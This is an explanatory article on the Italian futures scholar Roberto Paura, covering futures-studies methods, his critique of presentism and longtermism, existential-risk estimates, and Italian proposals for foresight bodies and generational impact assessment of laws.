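# Roberto Paura on foresight institutions and future generations in Italy

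## Who is Roberto Paura, and what does foresight involve?

Roberto Paura, born in 1986, is an Italian science journalist and futures scholar. In 2013 he founded the Italian Institute for the Future in Naples, now a foundation, and he still presides over it. He argues that Italian politics should attend to the long term, and he has commented on recent proposals to build foresight into the Italian state. His field is futures studies, the interdisciplinary study of probable, possible and preferable futures. People in the field use the plural because they do not try to predict the single future that will happen.

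Paura studied international relations and nuclear physics. In *All possible futures* (2023), an interview published by the Italian lighting manufacturer iGuzzini, he said that he was neither a political scientist nor a physicist, and that he was finishing a history degree without being a historian. He came to foresight through science journalism, which brought him into contact with experts from many fields and convinced him that the future was an urgent and badly neglected topic. According to a short biography by SZN, the marine research station in Naples, at one point after founding the institute he was editing a popular science series and working on a doctorate at the University of Perugia, funded by Italy's nuclear physics institute. He had also worked for Città della Scienza, the Naples science centre, and as a science journalist for several publications.

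### The institute and the field around it

An entry on the community forum Edgeryders, *Italian Institute for the Future*, describes the institute as the first Italian centre for futures studies. "First" probably claims too much. Paura himself told iGuzzini that he wanted to relaunch the field in Italy, where very few people worked on it at the start of the 2010s, and one can only relaunch what already existed. He traces the discipline's origins to the Club of Rome, the international group behind the 1972 study *The Limits to Growth*. The foundation's own book on female futurists, the Italian Institute for the Future's *Women in Futures Studies*, opens with Eleonora Barbieri Masini, who was teaching the subject in Rome decades before the institute existed. (Paura wrote the chapter on Elisabeth Mann Borgese, a campaigner for international law on the oceans.)

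The institute's stated aim is to strengthen what Paura calls the "capacity for the future" of citizens, young people, businesses and institutions. He told iGuzzini that this capacity combines knowledge and skill. People should know the global megatrends, the large, slow changes that run for decades, and understand where they lead. They should also have tools for changing the future to suit their own goals, or at least for softening its bad effects, rather than simply enduring it. He borrows the idea from Alvin Toffler, the American author of *Future Shock*, who wanted to democratise the debate about the future. Paura adds that the institute does not treat methods as an end in themselves or confine them to consultancy.

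One example of this work is a free public workshop the foundation called in Naples for 24 September 2026, the Italian Institute for the Future's *Piazza sul Futuro, Napoli 24 settembre*. It was part of Ecosistema Futuro, a coalition around the Italian Alliance for Sustainable Development. Participants needed no expertise. They were to spend two hours at working tables, some designing an Italian museum of the future and others working out how existing museums could "futurise" themselves. An archaeological museum, for example, might add to its account of the past a question about which futures visitors want to avoid and which they want to help build. The foundation uses the term "futures literacy" for this ability to think long term and imagine alternatives to the present.

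In earlier projects of a similar kind, the Italian Institute for the Future issued a guide to twenty global megatrends, set up a Center for European Futures with its own series of research papers, and worked with a partner in Albania to produce a handbook on digital skills for young people's political participation. Much of this work is teaching, publishing and bringing people together, which is quite different from advising ministers as they draft laws. That difference matters in judging how far Paura's ideas have reached government.

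The institute's journal, *Futuri*, covers a wide range of subjects. Its twentieth issue, from 2023, included Chabert's *NATO looking up*, on outer space and military security, and articles on basic income and on ChatGPT's threat to office jobs. The institute also runs a yearly Futures Studies Conference in Naples, organised with the help of the Italian branch of The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers.

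Paura's third organisation is the Association of Italian Futurists (AFI), whose members practise futures studies and have no connection to the art movement of the 1910s. iGuzzini credits him with founding it, though he did so with others. In the association's report on its May 2019 meeting, AFI (2019) names him, Roberto Poli and Mara Di Berardo as the three board members who did most of the work of choosing the papers. The meeting, on the future of organisations, took place in Rome at the National Council for Economics and Labour, a body that advises parliament and government. It was the third such meeting, and the second had been held in Bologna a year earlier.

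In May 2022 the institute and the Italian branch of the Millennium Project tried to find out how large this field is. They asked representatives of organisations, including informal groups, to fill in a short questionnaire, the Millennium Project's *Futures studies in Italy survey* (2022). It had three parts on the organisation, its areas of activity and the state of futures studies in Italy, and a fourth for notes. The organisers wanted to map who was working in the field and on what, and to list the main opportunities and threats. In 2023 *Futuri* published an article by Di Berardo, Facioni and Paura, *I Futures Studies in Italia*, subtitled "an exploratory analysis".

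The survey is rightly called exploratory. The call went out on 19 May with a deadline of 31 May, and it invited groups that already saw themselves as working in futures studies. It could easily have missed a ministry's planning unit that does similar work under another name. Two of the three authors, Paura and Di Berardo, also belonged to the organisations running the survey, so they were studying a field they worked in. A questionnaire like this can show who is active and what they think holds them back, but it is poorly suited to measuring whether anyone in power uses their results.

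### What *Occupare il futuro* argues

Paura (2022) sets out his position most fully in *Occupare il futuro* ("Occupying the Future"). According to the publisher's description, the book starts from an old dream of a science that could know future events in the way that the historical sciences know past ones. The best-known version of this dream is in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, where a mathematician invents "psychohistory" and calculates the fate of a galactic empire. The publisher credits the same dream with influencing economists, political scientists, military strategists and the early theorists of computing and control.

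The book identifies three obstacles to predicting the future. Human powers of prediction are limited, social systems are complex, and the future is not predetermined. Better data and faster computers might in principle reduce the first two obstacles. But if the book is right about the third, even the best instrument could not predict the future.

Paura (2024), in *About the history of Futures Studies*, a chapter for an academic handbook that Poli edited, makes the same point in more technical language. He writes that past and future have no "ontological symmetry," because past events are settled facts and future ones are not. He dates modern futures studies from the moment when scholars accepted this and moved away from futurology, the mid-twentieth-century attempt at scientific prediction, which he traces to nineteenth-century positivism. But he argues that the ambition to predict keeps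 resurfacing, even after the arrival of critical approaches, which question the dominant images of the future, and normative ones, which ask what kind of future people should want. He is also uneasy about the field's turn into a profession since the 1980s, and sees a risk that it will revive an old quarrel between positivists and prophets of decline.

*Occupare il futuro* describes the limits of forecasting, how it developed, and the scenarios futurologists have drawn up for global risks. It then proposes using forecasters' tools to imagine new possible futures. The book's description calls it a manifesto, and its purpose is to recover the capacity to aspire to a future radically different from today. This purpose connects the book to Paura's campaign against presentism, the habit of judging and deciding by present concerns alone. Presentism was also the theme of his guest appearance on Radio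 Radicale's *Oggi Futuro* (2026).

A tool for estimating what will probably happen does not obviously help anyone decide what ought to happen, and readers may not notice when a manifesto moves from one to the other. Paura addresses this problem by distinguishing three kinds of future and giving each its own methods.

### Three kinds of future and how to study them

When the interviewer for iGuzzini called the field "futurology", Paura corrected the term. He said futurology rests on the naive belief that "there is a foreseeable future out there", and so studies only probable futures. About fifty years ago, futures studies widened the scope to include possible and preferable futures, and how the three depend on one another.

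Methods for probable futures are mostly statistical. An analyst takes a historical series, such as births per year, fits a trend and extends it, assuming that whatever produced the trend will continue. Where no long series exists, researchers can use a Delphi survey, which Paura describes as partly quantitative and partly qualitative. The organisers ask selected experts how probable an event is and how much it would matter. The experts usually answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of everyone's replies, and then revise their own, for two or more rounds. Anonymity keeps the most senior expert from deciding the result, but it doesn't correct errors that all the experts share.

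Studying possible futures requires qualitative work. Horizon scanning is the systematic reading of many sources to follow megatrends, catch new phenomena early and spot "wild cards", improbable events with large consequences. Analysts use its findings to build scenarios, which are detailed descriptions of how things might develop. Paura treats scenario building as the last stage of any analysis of the future, and as a way to describe only the most probable future, explore several possible ones, or picture a preferable one and work out what to do now to reach it.

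*Mission-oriented scenarios*, an article on foresight for cities, sorts the methods more neatly than Paura does, with Delphi for probable futures, scenario planning for possible ones and "normative" scenarios for preferred ones. Paura's looser arrangement seems closer to how people work. The article itself mentions a method that fits two of these categories, the "Four Futures" of the American political scientist Jim Dator, in which a group imagines its subject under continued growth, collapse, strict discipline and radical transformation. The exercise explores what could happen and also makes people notice what they would want.

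Population ageing illustrates the difference between the three, though Paura does not work through this example. Suppose Italy's health ministry is planning care for the elderly in 2051, when Paura turns 65.

The probable future comes first. Everyone who will be 65 or older in 2051 has already been born, so analysts can project their number from existing records, and the main uncertainties are death rates and migration. A Delphi survey of doctors and economists could add an estimate of how likely a treatment that delays dementia is to arrive by 2040. The ministry can then estimate roughly how many nurses and care places it will need if present trends hold, with a margin of error.

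To explore possible futures, the ministry considers how many foreign care workers will choose Italy over richer countries and how far medicine will shorten the years in which old people depend on others. The projection cannot settle either question. Each can turn out high or low, and combining them gives four scenarios. The ministry then tests a plan to build large residential homes against these scenarios. The homes lack staff if few workers come and dependency stays long, and many beds stand empty if medicine does well. Training more nurses and adapting ordinary flats look sensible in all four. Unlike a single projection, the scenarios let the ministry see which of its plans would still work if the projection were wrong.

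Planning for a preferable future starts with what people want. If a public consultation found that most Italians want to grow old in their own homes, officials would work backwards from that goal. For enough flats to be suitable by 2051, most of the conversion would have to happen in the 2030s and 2040s, so the building rules and the money would have to be in place by about 2030. The ministry would then know what it has to decide now. But no method can determine whose preferences count, and many of the people who will be paying for older people's care in 2051 are children today or not yet born.

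### From methods to government

Strategic foresight is the organised use of futures methods, such as scenarios and horizon scanning, to inform decisions. In an October 2025 report, Italy's National School of Administration (SNA), which trains civil servants, similarly describes foresight as an exercise in several phases that analyses futures and generates new inputs for policy (SNA, 2025).

A foresight office therefore does a different job from a forecasting office, even when both study the same subject. The forecasters would give the health ministry a figure for 2051, which anyone could check that year. The foresight office would give it the four scenarios and an assessment of how each plan would fare in them. At least three of those scenarios will never happen, but the office has still done good work if it led the ministry to choose a more robust plan. That is much harder to establish.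 To address this problem, Fasoli and Poli (2024) propose evaluating forecasting, foresight and anticipation separately, as three components of futures studies. Poli uses "anticipation" to mean acting on what the other two provide. The difficulty is a real weakness of foresight as a public service, since an office whose work can't be proved wrong may also find it hard to show that its work was useful.

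The two kinds of office still need each other, because scenarios would be mere speculation without the demographers' projections, and a ministry that had only the projections would plan for a single future. Some Italian ministries have begun working on foresight. An April 2025 volume from the same school, SNA (2025), has chapters on the environment ministry, which looks at foresight in connection with sustainable development policy, and on the foreign ministry, which has a unit that combines analysis, planning, statistics and historical records.

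A government may have such a unit and still make decisions without reading its work, so De Vito and Radaelli (2023), in *Another brick in the wall*, argue for "embedded" foresight. When a government is fully organised so that foresight regularly shapes laws, plans and budgets, this is called anticipatory governance. The Italian term, *governance anticipante*, appears in the title of Di Donato and Miggiano (2025), *Una governance anticipante per l'Italia*, a paper on which Paura commented. The OECD's *Assessing the anticipatory innovation governance context in Lithuania, Italy, and Malta* examines such arrangements along two dimensions: "agency", broadly the skills and tools that officials have for the work, and the "authorising environment", broadly whether the system around them allows the work and ensures that its results are considered. In the ageing example, a capable team in the health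 ministry would provide agency, but there would be an authorising environment only if the budget could not pass until somebody had looked at the four scenarios.

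## Why does he want politics to look further ahead?

A rule that holds up a budget until somebody has read four scenarios costs officials time and ministers some freedom, so anyone who wants one has to explain why the distant future deserves it. Paura gives his reasons in two short texts. One is a 2025 editorial for the institute's journal *Futuri*, with a title that plays on two Italian verbs: *Osare, e non usare, il futuro*, or "Dare the future, don't use it". The other is an essay of April 2023, Paura's *Il problema con Elon Musk e con il lungotermismo* ("The problem with Elon Musk and with longtermism"). He wrote neither of them for lawmakers, and readers have to assemble the political argument themselves. It runs roughly like this:

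1. Since the 1980s, people who study the future for a living have cut their horizon from a century to about a decade, and they now mostly help organisations carry the present forward.
2. A society that looks no further than that comes to treat its current arrangements as the only possible ones.
3. Technology billionaires still talk about the distant future, and their critics are tempted to respond by dismissing long-term thinking altogether.
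4. If the critics do that, the billionaires will have the subject to themselves. Democratic politics therefore needs a long view of its own.

Paura does not state that last point explicitly. He comes closest in the essay, when he defends a 2013 call to reform the world's institutions for the long term.

### From a century to ten years

In his editorial, Paura says forecasts began to shorten in the 1980s, when futures studies started to adopt methods from business management. He writes that earlier futurists were concerned mostly with the world as a whole, and that the approach of the year 2000 encouraged them to build large simulations and run studies spanning several decades. *The Limits to Growth*, for example, made projections in 1972 that ran to 2100, 128 years ahead. Today, he writes, analyses rarely go beyond ten years, because companies answer first to their shareholders and can hardly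 imagine looking further. He also thinks forecasts became shorter because the great hopes of social emancipation had failed or turned into dystopias.

Paura associates short horizons with firms that pay for foresight because they want to avoid big surprises. Analysts working for such a firm extend the present across the next decade and make whatever is strange about that decade fit the firm's own ideas. Paura calls this "domesticating" the future. It produces a copy of the present, which is then taken for the only possible future. He also calls this "using" the future, because it treats the future as one more resource for today's needs. He does not want to bring back the gurus, and he thinks it excellent that the profession is becoming respectable, but he objects to work that has only practical uses.

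He finds the same worry in Raffaello Franchini, a pupil of the philosopher Benedetto Croce, who wrote in 1964 that people in power care about keeping it and have no interest in knowing what is coming. (A footnote adds that Paura's maternal grandfather was in the same first class as Franchini at the institute Croce opened in Naples after the war.)

One famous study is weak evidence for a trend across a whole field. Climate scientists still model emissions to 2100. *Il futuro è un bene comune. Costruiamolo insieme*, from Ecosistema Futuro, the coalition behind the Naples workshop, promises to explore possible futures up to the same year. But the issue of *Futuri* that the editorial introduces has an article on the social cooperatives of Veneto in 2038, which is close to the range Paura complains about. His claim seems right for consultancy but doubtful for research in general.

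More broadly, Paura is attacking presentism. The French historian François Hartog used the word in the subtitle of a 2003 book on how societies experience time, and in *Tra incertezze e disorientamento*, Hartog (2025) traces the idea forward to the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch of human influence on the planet. Tarpino, in a July 2025 review of the philosopher Roman Krznaric's book on how to be a good ancestor, describes presentism as a despotism of the present that wipes out past and future, but she believes it already belongs to yesterday. Paura, however, writes that some critics of longtermism now speak well of presentism, which until recently people regarded as the great evil of the modern age. He has since returned to the subject in his Radio Radicale appearance on 3 September 2026, titled "Learning to inhabit 'deep time', against the trap of the present".

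### Agreeing with Musk's critics, up to a point

In the 2023 essay, Paura reviews *L'uomo che vuole risolvere il futuro* ("The man who wants to solve the future"), a book on Musk by the Italian writer Fabio Chiusi, and accepts most of it. He remembers Musk in 2015 as a pleasant change from executives who made their money from smartphones and social networks. By 2023 he had concluded that Musk cared less about the future than about imposing his own version of it. He agrees with Chiusi that the underlying error is "technological solutionism", the belief that engineers can solve social and political problems by calculation if politics doesn't interfere.

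Chiusi argues that Musk differs from other technology magnates in his longtermism, the view that protecting humanity's long-run future is a key moral priority because future people count as much as present ones. Longtermism gives top priority to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Chiusi's best point is that other problems then get neglected. Musk called for rules on artificial intelligence, yet he took no part in the debate on the European Union's AI law and ignored campaigns against biometric surveillance and discriminatory algorithms.

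Paura also quotes harsher critics. The journalist Andrea Daniele Signorelli called longtermism a "millenarian sect", and the philosopher Émile Torres called it the world's most dangerous secular creed. Here Paura starts to disagree, arguing that if people associate every mention of the long term with a sect, they will reject several worthwhile ideas along with longtermism.

Paura cites *Now for the Long Term*, a 2013 report by an Oxford Martin School commission. Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, chaired the commission, and its members included the economist Amartya Sen and the former Chilean president Michelle Bachelet. They wanted world institutions to pay more attention to long-term problems and to the welfare of coming generations. Paura asks whether that is extremism. He adds that concern for future generations has even entered the Italian constitution, through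 a 2022 reform of Article 9 that the Italian Alliance for Sustainable Development (ASviS, 2026) counts among its successes.

He also cites the British astronomer Martin Rees, who sat in the House of Lords and was president of the Royal Society until 2010. *Interpretare il futuro?*, an earlier essay by Paura, describes Rees reading the space comic *Eagle* as a boy. Rees founded Cambridge's centre for existential risk and pressed for a parliamentary commission on future generations. He writes about artificial intelligence and posthumans, subjects that might associate him with Musk, but he has also spent years warning about unregulated technology and the limits of science.

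Demographic decline is the hardest of Paura's examples, because Musk is obsessed with it. Chiusi thinks Musk's view of people as stores of value leads easily to opposition to abortion. Paura replies that the worry still has a basis, because societies are not ready for falling populations. He adds that those who welcome the fall as good for the planet forget that birth rates drop as incomes rise, and that richer people consume more. For example, if a population shrinks by a fifth while each person's footprint grows by half, total damage rises by 20% (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2). But if the population had not shrunk, damage would have risen by 50%, so the argument shows only that fewer births will not save the planet by themselves. Ageing is still a good example for Paura, because governments can see it coming decades ahead. He takes the general inattention to it as a measure of how strong presentism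 is.

He concludes that the main danger is leaving Musk free to define the long term. Everyone else would then retreat into the present, while the solutionists designed futures to suit rich white Western men. A headline in SISSA's *Roberto Paura a Trieste*, from before a festival appearance, attributes a similar view to him about Big Tech as a whole, which he thinks could "colonise" the future.

### Climate, asteroids and Toby Ord's numbers

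Critics charge that longtermists must rank asteroids above climate change. Paura traces this charge to *What We Owe the Future* (2022), by the philosopher William MacAskill. In Paura's reading, the book implies that preventing a disaster that would kill everybody always takes priority over preventing one that would kill 99% of humanity. An asteroid could kill everybody and warming probably could not, so the asteroid comes first even though it is much less likely.

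Paura then says matters are less clear-cut. MacAskill writes at length about the benefits of decarbonisation. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change this century at 1 in 1,000. He puts the chance of an extinction-level impact, as Paura reports it, at 1 in 150 million, so on these figures the climate catastrophe is 150,000 times as likely.

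Both numbers come from Ord, but they measure different things.

| Event in the next hundred years | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| An asteroid 10 km or more across hits the Earth | 1 in 150 million |
| An asteroid or comet of any size causes an existential catastrophe | 1 in 1 million |
| Climate change causes an existential catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 |

Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, uses the smallest figure only for the largest class of asteroid. Writers call such a collision "extinction-level" because of its size, though Ord, quoted in Works in Progress, thinks people might survive it. The fair comparison is between the two existential estimates, which ScienceAlert lists side by side and which differ by a factor of 1,000.

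The overall figure for impacts is the higher one because astronomers have very probably found every asteroid of 10 km or more near the Earth's orbit, while comets are hard to spot and a few smaller asteroids may remain. Newberry gives about 1 in 120,000 for an asteroid between 1 and 10 km and roughly the same for comets, or 1 in 60,000 together. If some 6% of those impacts ended humanity's prospects for good, the total would come to one in a million. (The 6% is a back-calculation, for illustration.)

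Ord warns that each of these numbers could easily be three times too high or too low. If the two were wrong in opposite directions, the ratio could be as low as about 110 or as high as 9,000. The climate figure has probably also fallen. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) noted that it depended on warming turning out much more severe than many people expect, and by 2024 the worst cases looked less likely. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord points out that emissions are heading for a level between the lower two of the four standard pathways. The UN's climate panel has also narrowed its likely range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Ord offers no new estimate, but his old one would have to shrink a thousandfold to match the one for asteroids.

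So Paura overstates the gap by a factor of 150, but his point still holds. A longtermist who trusts Ord should worry about the climate far more than about asteroids. Shortly afterwards, Paura attributes Musk's preference for Mars over the energy transition to longtermist ideology, which is odd because Ord's figures for climate and asteroids do not support that preference. Justifying it would take a further premise, such as that a colony on Mars would insure humanity against many dangers at once.

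The figures do not refute the other half of the charge, the rule about 99% and 100%. Its force depends on how many future people one assumes. Newberry's cautious figure for a humanity that never leaves the Earth is around 10¹⁴ future lives. If a disaster kills 99% of some 8 billion people and the survivors recover, 7.9 billion lives are lost. Extinction also loses the remaining 1% and the 10¹⁴ future lives, which makes the loss about 12,600 times as large. Somebody who simply adds up lives should put the 99% disaster first whenever it is more than 12,600 times as likely, so "always" is too strong. But Newberry also considers a humanity that fills the Solar System, with 10²⁷ lives to come. That raises the threshold above 10¹⁷, which makes "always" true in practice.

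Paura asks whether worrying about an unlikely asteroid has to be eccentric. On the figures below it does not, even for someone who has no theory about the far future and counts only people alive at the time. The search for asteroids has cost about $600 million. Before it began, the chance of a 1–10 km impact in a given century was about 1 in 5,000, and such an impact might have killed 1.9 billion people. Newberry assumes a 1 in 20 chance that early warning would prevent those deaths. The search would then save 19,000 lives in expectation, at about $31,600 each, while governments commonly value a life at around $9 million. The 1 in 20 is a placeholder, but the search would still be worth its cost if the chance were a hundred times smaller.

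### Can he keep future generations and drop longtermism?

Paura separates the two mostly by naming people, with Lamy, Sen and Rees on one side and Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the other. His own essay shows that they are hard to divide this way. The Oxford Martin School also helped to launch the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed until it closed in 2024 and where Ord worked. Paura mentions the connection as a reason not to condemn everything that came out of Oxford. Torres could equally cite it as proof that the respectable commission and the "sect" have common origins.

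Both camps think that a person's date of birth does not make them matter less, but they can draw different conclusions from this. Someone who believes in justice between generations can say that the living owe certain things to those who come later, such as a tolerable climate and public finances that still work. These obligations are limited, whereas the total value of all possible lives grows with whatever future one imagines. Newberry finds that the asteroid search saves a future life for about $18,000 if humanity stays on Earth. If humanity spreads through the Solar System, the same search with the same telescopes saves around 500 million lives per dollar.

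A method that lets a guess about space settlement outweigh every present need deserves suspicion, though Torres's language may be overheated. Chiusi's complaint about people as stores of value describes that method well, but it describes MacAskill and Ord less well. Ord told the Future of Life Institute, one of the bodies Musk has funded, that he was motivated by how good the future could be if humanity survives its risks. He has revised his views as the evidence changed, and he credits action on emissions with making the world safer. One can disagree with his numbers without calling them the work of a cult.

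Paura never says where concern for the future should stop. He passes over Bostrom's calculations about billions of billions of unborn people without refuting them. Drawing on *Occupare il futuro*, he could reply that nobody can count the inhabitants of a future that is not predetermined, and that politics should leave later generations able to choose for themselves. This reply works against the calculations, but much less against the view that extinction would be far worse than a disaster people recover from, because that view doesn't depend on them. His separation therefore holds up well for pensions, birth rates and most climate policy, but it blurs on extinction risks, where he is closer to Ord than he acknowledges in his essay.

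### Does a foresight office "use" the future?

Read strictly, the editorial's criticism applies to government foresight too. A health ministry that tests its plans for care homes against four scenarios treats the future as a resource for a present need. Franchini's remark about power applies to a cabinet at least as well as to a company. Ministers also face an election within five years, and Paura finds even a ten-year horizon too short in business.

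People who want such offices in Italy usually have the opposite worry, that Italian governments hardly take the future into account at all. A text published by Astrid, an Italian policy research foundation, argues that the country has no institutions able to produce foresight and bind the government to consider it. Long-term discipline comes largely from outside, through European directives, climate agreements and limits on debt.

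The two worries are compatible, since Paura objects to foresight that has only practical uses. An office could meet his objection by also asking questions its minister had not set, such as whether the country should rely on residential homes at all. The editorial contains no advice on how to protect that freedom. Looking further ahead than one parliamentary term would help, as would a duty to publish scenarios even when they embarrass the government. But both conditions would make the office a nuisance to its funders, who can close it. The warning applies most to the kind of office a government would accept most easily, which is a small unit that reports only to the minister, looks ten years ahead and keeps its scenarios confidential.

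## What is proposed for Italy, and what is his part in it?

As far as his published writing shows, Paura has not drawn up a plan for such an office, a parliamentary committee or a guardian for future generations. When iGuzzini asked him in 2023 what his institute was for, he talked about public knowledge and practical tools and did not mention any body that Italy should create. He comes closest to a proposal in the essay on Musk, where he cites Martin Rees's call for a parliamentary commission on future generations as an example of sensible long-term thinking.

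The Italian Institute for the Future does not seem to have proposed such a body either. Its *Center for European Futures* published a policy proposal, but it was about European Union cultural policy after the pandemic closed cultural venues. The institute also helped organise the futurists' 2019 meeting at the National Council for Economics and Labour (CNEL), but the meeting was not about reforming government.

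### Paura among the commentators

The proposals now under discussion come from Ecosistema Futuro, a coalition launched in May 2025 by the Italian Alliance for Sustainable Development (ASviS), of which the institute is an institutional member, with universities, research centres, civil society groups, consultancies and media. By March 2026 the coalition had more than 70 members, according to *La valutazione d’impatto generazionale delle leggi* (Giovannini and Milano, 2026). One of its main aims is to strengthen anticipatory governance in Italy. Its sponsors include the energy company IREN, the recruitment group Randstad and Toyota's forklift business, which is a little awkward given Paura's worry about foresight that companies pay for.

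Ecosistema Futuro publishes its ideas in a series of "Future Papers". In the first, from September 2025, Di Donato and Miggiano thank nineteen people for suggestions and comments, including Paura and his colleagues from the futurists' association, Roberto Poli and Mara Di Berardo. The paper states that its authors alone are responsible for the text, and it does not show which suggestions were Paura's or whether he agrees with the result. Pietrabissa and Poli (2025) thank him again, as one of six people, in *Promuovere l'alfabetizzazione ai futuri*. Its subject, futures literacy, is much closer to his institute's work. The 2026 paper by Giovannini and Milano, which deals with a law already in force, does not credit him.

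### The bodies that Di Donato and Miggiano propose

Di Donato and Miggiano want five things in place by 2027: a foresight capacity for the government, an assessment of how new laws would affect later generations, new institutions with a mandate for the future, foresight skills throughout the civil service, and a national citizens' assembly. They offer four alternative designs for the government's own foresight, listed in the first four rows of this table.

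| Proposed body | Where it would sit | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Foresight Unit | Prime minister's office | Work across government, alongside smaller units in the main ministries |
| Public institute for futures studies | Outside the ministries, with independent governance | Supply research to the government, including work on future generations |
| National Council for Strategic Foresight | An existing institution with a wider remit | Propose laws, after hearing business, unions and young people |
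| Parliamentary Budget Office | Parliament, where it already works | Extend its work under a broader, longer-term mandate |
| Commissioner for future generations | An independent office | Warn Parliament about a risky decision and use moral pressure |
| Department or Ministry for the Future | Government, in place of the youth policy department | Run policy for future generations; as a ministry, with its own budget |
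| National Assembly on the Future | A representative group of citizens | Draft proposals that Parliament would have to debate |

Di Donato and Miggiano do not name the institution that would become the National Council, but the description fits the CNEL, which already brings employers and unions together and has a constitutional right to propose laws. The futurists met in its building in 2019.

The four alternatives differ most in whom they would answer to. A unit beside the prime minister would be close to the decisions, but the prime minister could ignore it or shut it down. An independent institute could publish unwelcome scenarios, but ministers might never read them. The Parliamentary Budget Office looks like the most practical choice because it already exists, has staff, and belongs to Parliament rather than to the government whose plans it examines. However, its staff are budget specialists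 and would need training to work on questions beyond public finance.

Di Donato and Miggiano also insist that foresight needs an explicit mandate within policymaking. They don't draft one, so they leave open who would have to read a scenario and at what stage of a bill. They give no costs or staff numbers for any of the proposed bodies. One of their foreign examples, Policy Horizons Canada, has 40 permanent experts and involves about 200 more.

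Smaller ministries and town councils could not afford anything like that. For them, the paper suggests copying the European Commission's "foresight on demand", a fund that lets an office buy a single piece of work, such as a horizon scan or a set of scenarios, when it needs one. This is the paper's most modest idea and probably the easiest to start.

The assembly is the idea that Ecosistema Futuro can try without waiting for the state, and the coalition planned a first experiment by 2027. One model is Norway, where in 2025 seven non-governmental organisations ran an exercise with 40,000 randomly chosen citizens, 66 of whom formed a panel to discuss the country's future, including how to invest its $1.8 trillion sovereign wealth fund. The other is the French climate assembly of 2019–2020, which the government organised with 150 citizens chosen by lot. An Italian trial on the Norwegian pattern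 would lack the one power that Di Donato and Miggiano want the assembly to have, because a coalition of associations can convene citizens but cannot oblige Parliament to debate what they write.

### Can anyone represent people who do not exist?

A commissioner for future generations would speak for people who have not been born. Morelli (2021), in *Ritorno al futuro*, treats future generations as a "fiction" that raises a problem for the representativeness of democratic institutions. People born in 2080 cannot choose a representative today, tell her what they want or remove her if she ignores them, as voters can with a member of parliament. If one candidate for commissioner said that they would want less public debt and another said that they would want more railways, living politicians would choose between the two, and none of the people represented could contradict either candidate.

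Menga (2021), in *Il futuro di cui dobbiamo rispondere*, still defends representation. Many writers who want to include the unborn in democracy start from the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, but Menga thinks this principle has serious problems. He argues that representation can do better if one stresses its "responsive" character, which can reduce both presentism and paternalism. Menga (2022), in *Dare voce alle generazioni future*, returned to the question after a reference to future generations was added to the constitution. His approach gives a commissioner a reason to speak for future generations, but it doesn't obviously help her choose between priorities such as the debt and the railways.

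A simpler answer to Morelli's objection is that people can have duties to those who come later without anyone representing them. Morelli's own subtitle suggests this by calling the intergenerational perspective a necessary form of political responsibility. Italy's Constitutional Court reasoned this way in 2024, in a case about the petrochemical complex at Priolo in Sicily. It wrote that present generations owe people who do not yet exist "a precise duty" to leave the environment as intact as possible. A commissioner who reminds Parliament of that duty needs no mandate from the unborn. Morelli's objection would be much stronger against a body that could propose or block laws in their name, which the commissioner in this plan could not do.

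### What Italian law already requires

The Court had a text to rely on because Parliament amended the constitution in 2022. Article 9 now commits the Republic to protect the environment, biodiversity and ecosystems "also in the interest of future generations", and Article 41 forbids private business to harm health or the environment. Di Donato and Miggiano think this puts Italy among the leading countries, at least on paper. They also cite an estimate that more than 40% of written constitutions mention future generations, so the wording is less unusual than it sounds. It is also narrow, because Article 9 mentions future generations only in connection with nature and does not cover what they are owed in pensions, schools or public debt.

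Law 167 of 2025 is broader. It began as a government bill to simplify legislation, and the Chamber of Deputies gave it final approval on 29 October 2025, a few weeks after Di Donato and Miggiano had urged Parliament to complete its passage. Article 4 first sets out the principle that the laws of the Republic promote fairness between generations. It then introduces generational impact assessment (*valutazione di impatto generazionale*, or VIG), an advance analysis of the environmental or social effects that a government measure would have on young people and future generations. The assessment is part of the regulatory impact analysis that a 2005 law already provides for, so the ministry that drafts the measure carries it out.

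The duty covers only the government's measures, so it leaves out bills written by members of parliament. It also leaves out amendments, which Giovannini and Milano recommend that Parliament learn to assess. The most serious gap is that it excludes decree-laws, the emergency measures that take effect at once and lapse unless Parliament converts them within 60 days. Italian governments across the political spectrum have used them heavily.

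Giovannini and Milano answer that a later paragraph requires the assessment "in any case" when a measure has significant environmental or social effects on the young or on future generations. They may be right that this covers important decree-laws after all, but the paragraph doesn't mention them, and a government in a hurry will prefer the reading that exempts it. The rule is also somewhat circular, since a ministry has to judge whether the effects are significant before it has assessed them.

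Articles 4 and 5 contain no penalty for a ministry that skips the assessment or does it badly. The law describes the VIG as an "informative tool", and a government may present a bill to Parliament unchanged even if the assessment shows that it would harm people born in 2050.

### A pension bill goes through the assessment

Suppose the labour ministry drafts a bill that lets people retire two years early, and the state borrows €10 billion to pay for it. Because this is an ordinary government bill, the ministry has to include a generational assessment in its impact analysis.

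It then needs criteria, which the law leaves to a decree by the prime minister. Without them, officials could borrow a method that Giovannini and Milano describe, developed by the School of International Futures and the Gulbenkian Foundation. The Bank of Portugal has already tried it on a pension reform. The method tests whether a measure disadvantages people at a particular stage of life or in a particular period, makes inequality more likely to pass from one generation to the next, restricts the choices of future generations, or moves society away from the future it wants.

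Italy pays about €85 billion a year in interest on a debt of just over €3,000 billion, or roughly 2.8%. At that rate, the new borrowing costs about €280 million a year until Italy repays it. The OECD expects the population aged 20 to 64 to shrink by 34% by 2060. Leaving inflation and wage growth aside, each working-age person's share of that cost would then be about 50% larger than today (1 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 1.5). They would also have more pensioners to support, with 0.76 older people for each person of working age, up from 0.41 now.

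Borrowing also restricts later choices, because money spent on interest is not available for schools. The question about what future society wants is harder to answer, because Italy has never agreed on one. The ministry would have to invent an answer or leave it blank, which is a fair argument for holding a citizens' assembly first.

The method then sorts measures into clearly fair, clearly unfair and in need of further study. Our bill probably belongs in the last group, because early retirement might open jobs for young people or spare workers whose health is failing. Officials would estimate those effects, consult the people concerned and test the bill against several scenarios, such as high immigration, which would spread the interest over more taxpayers.

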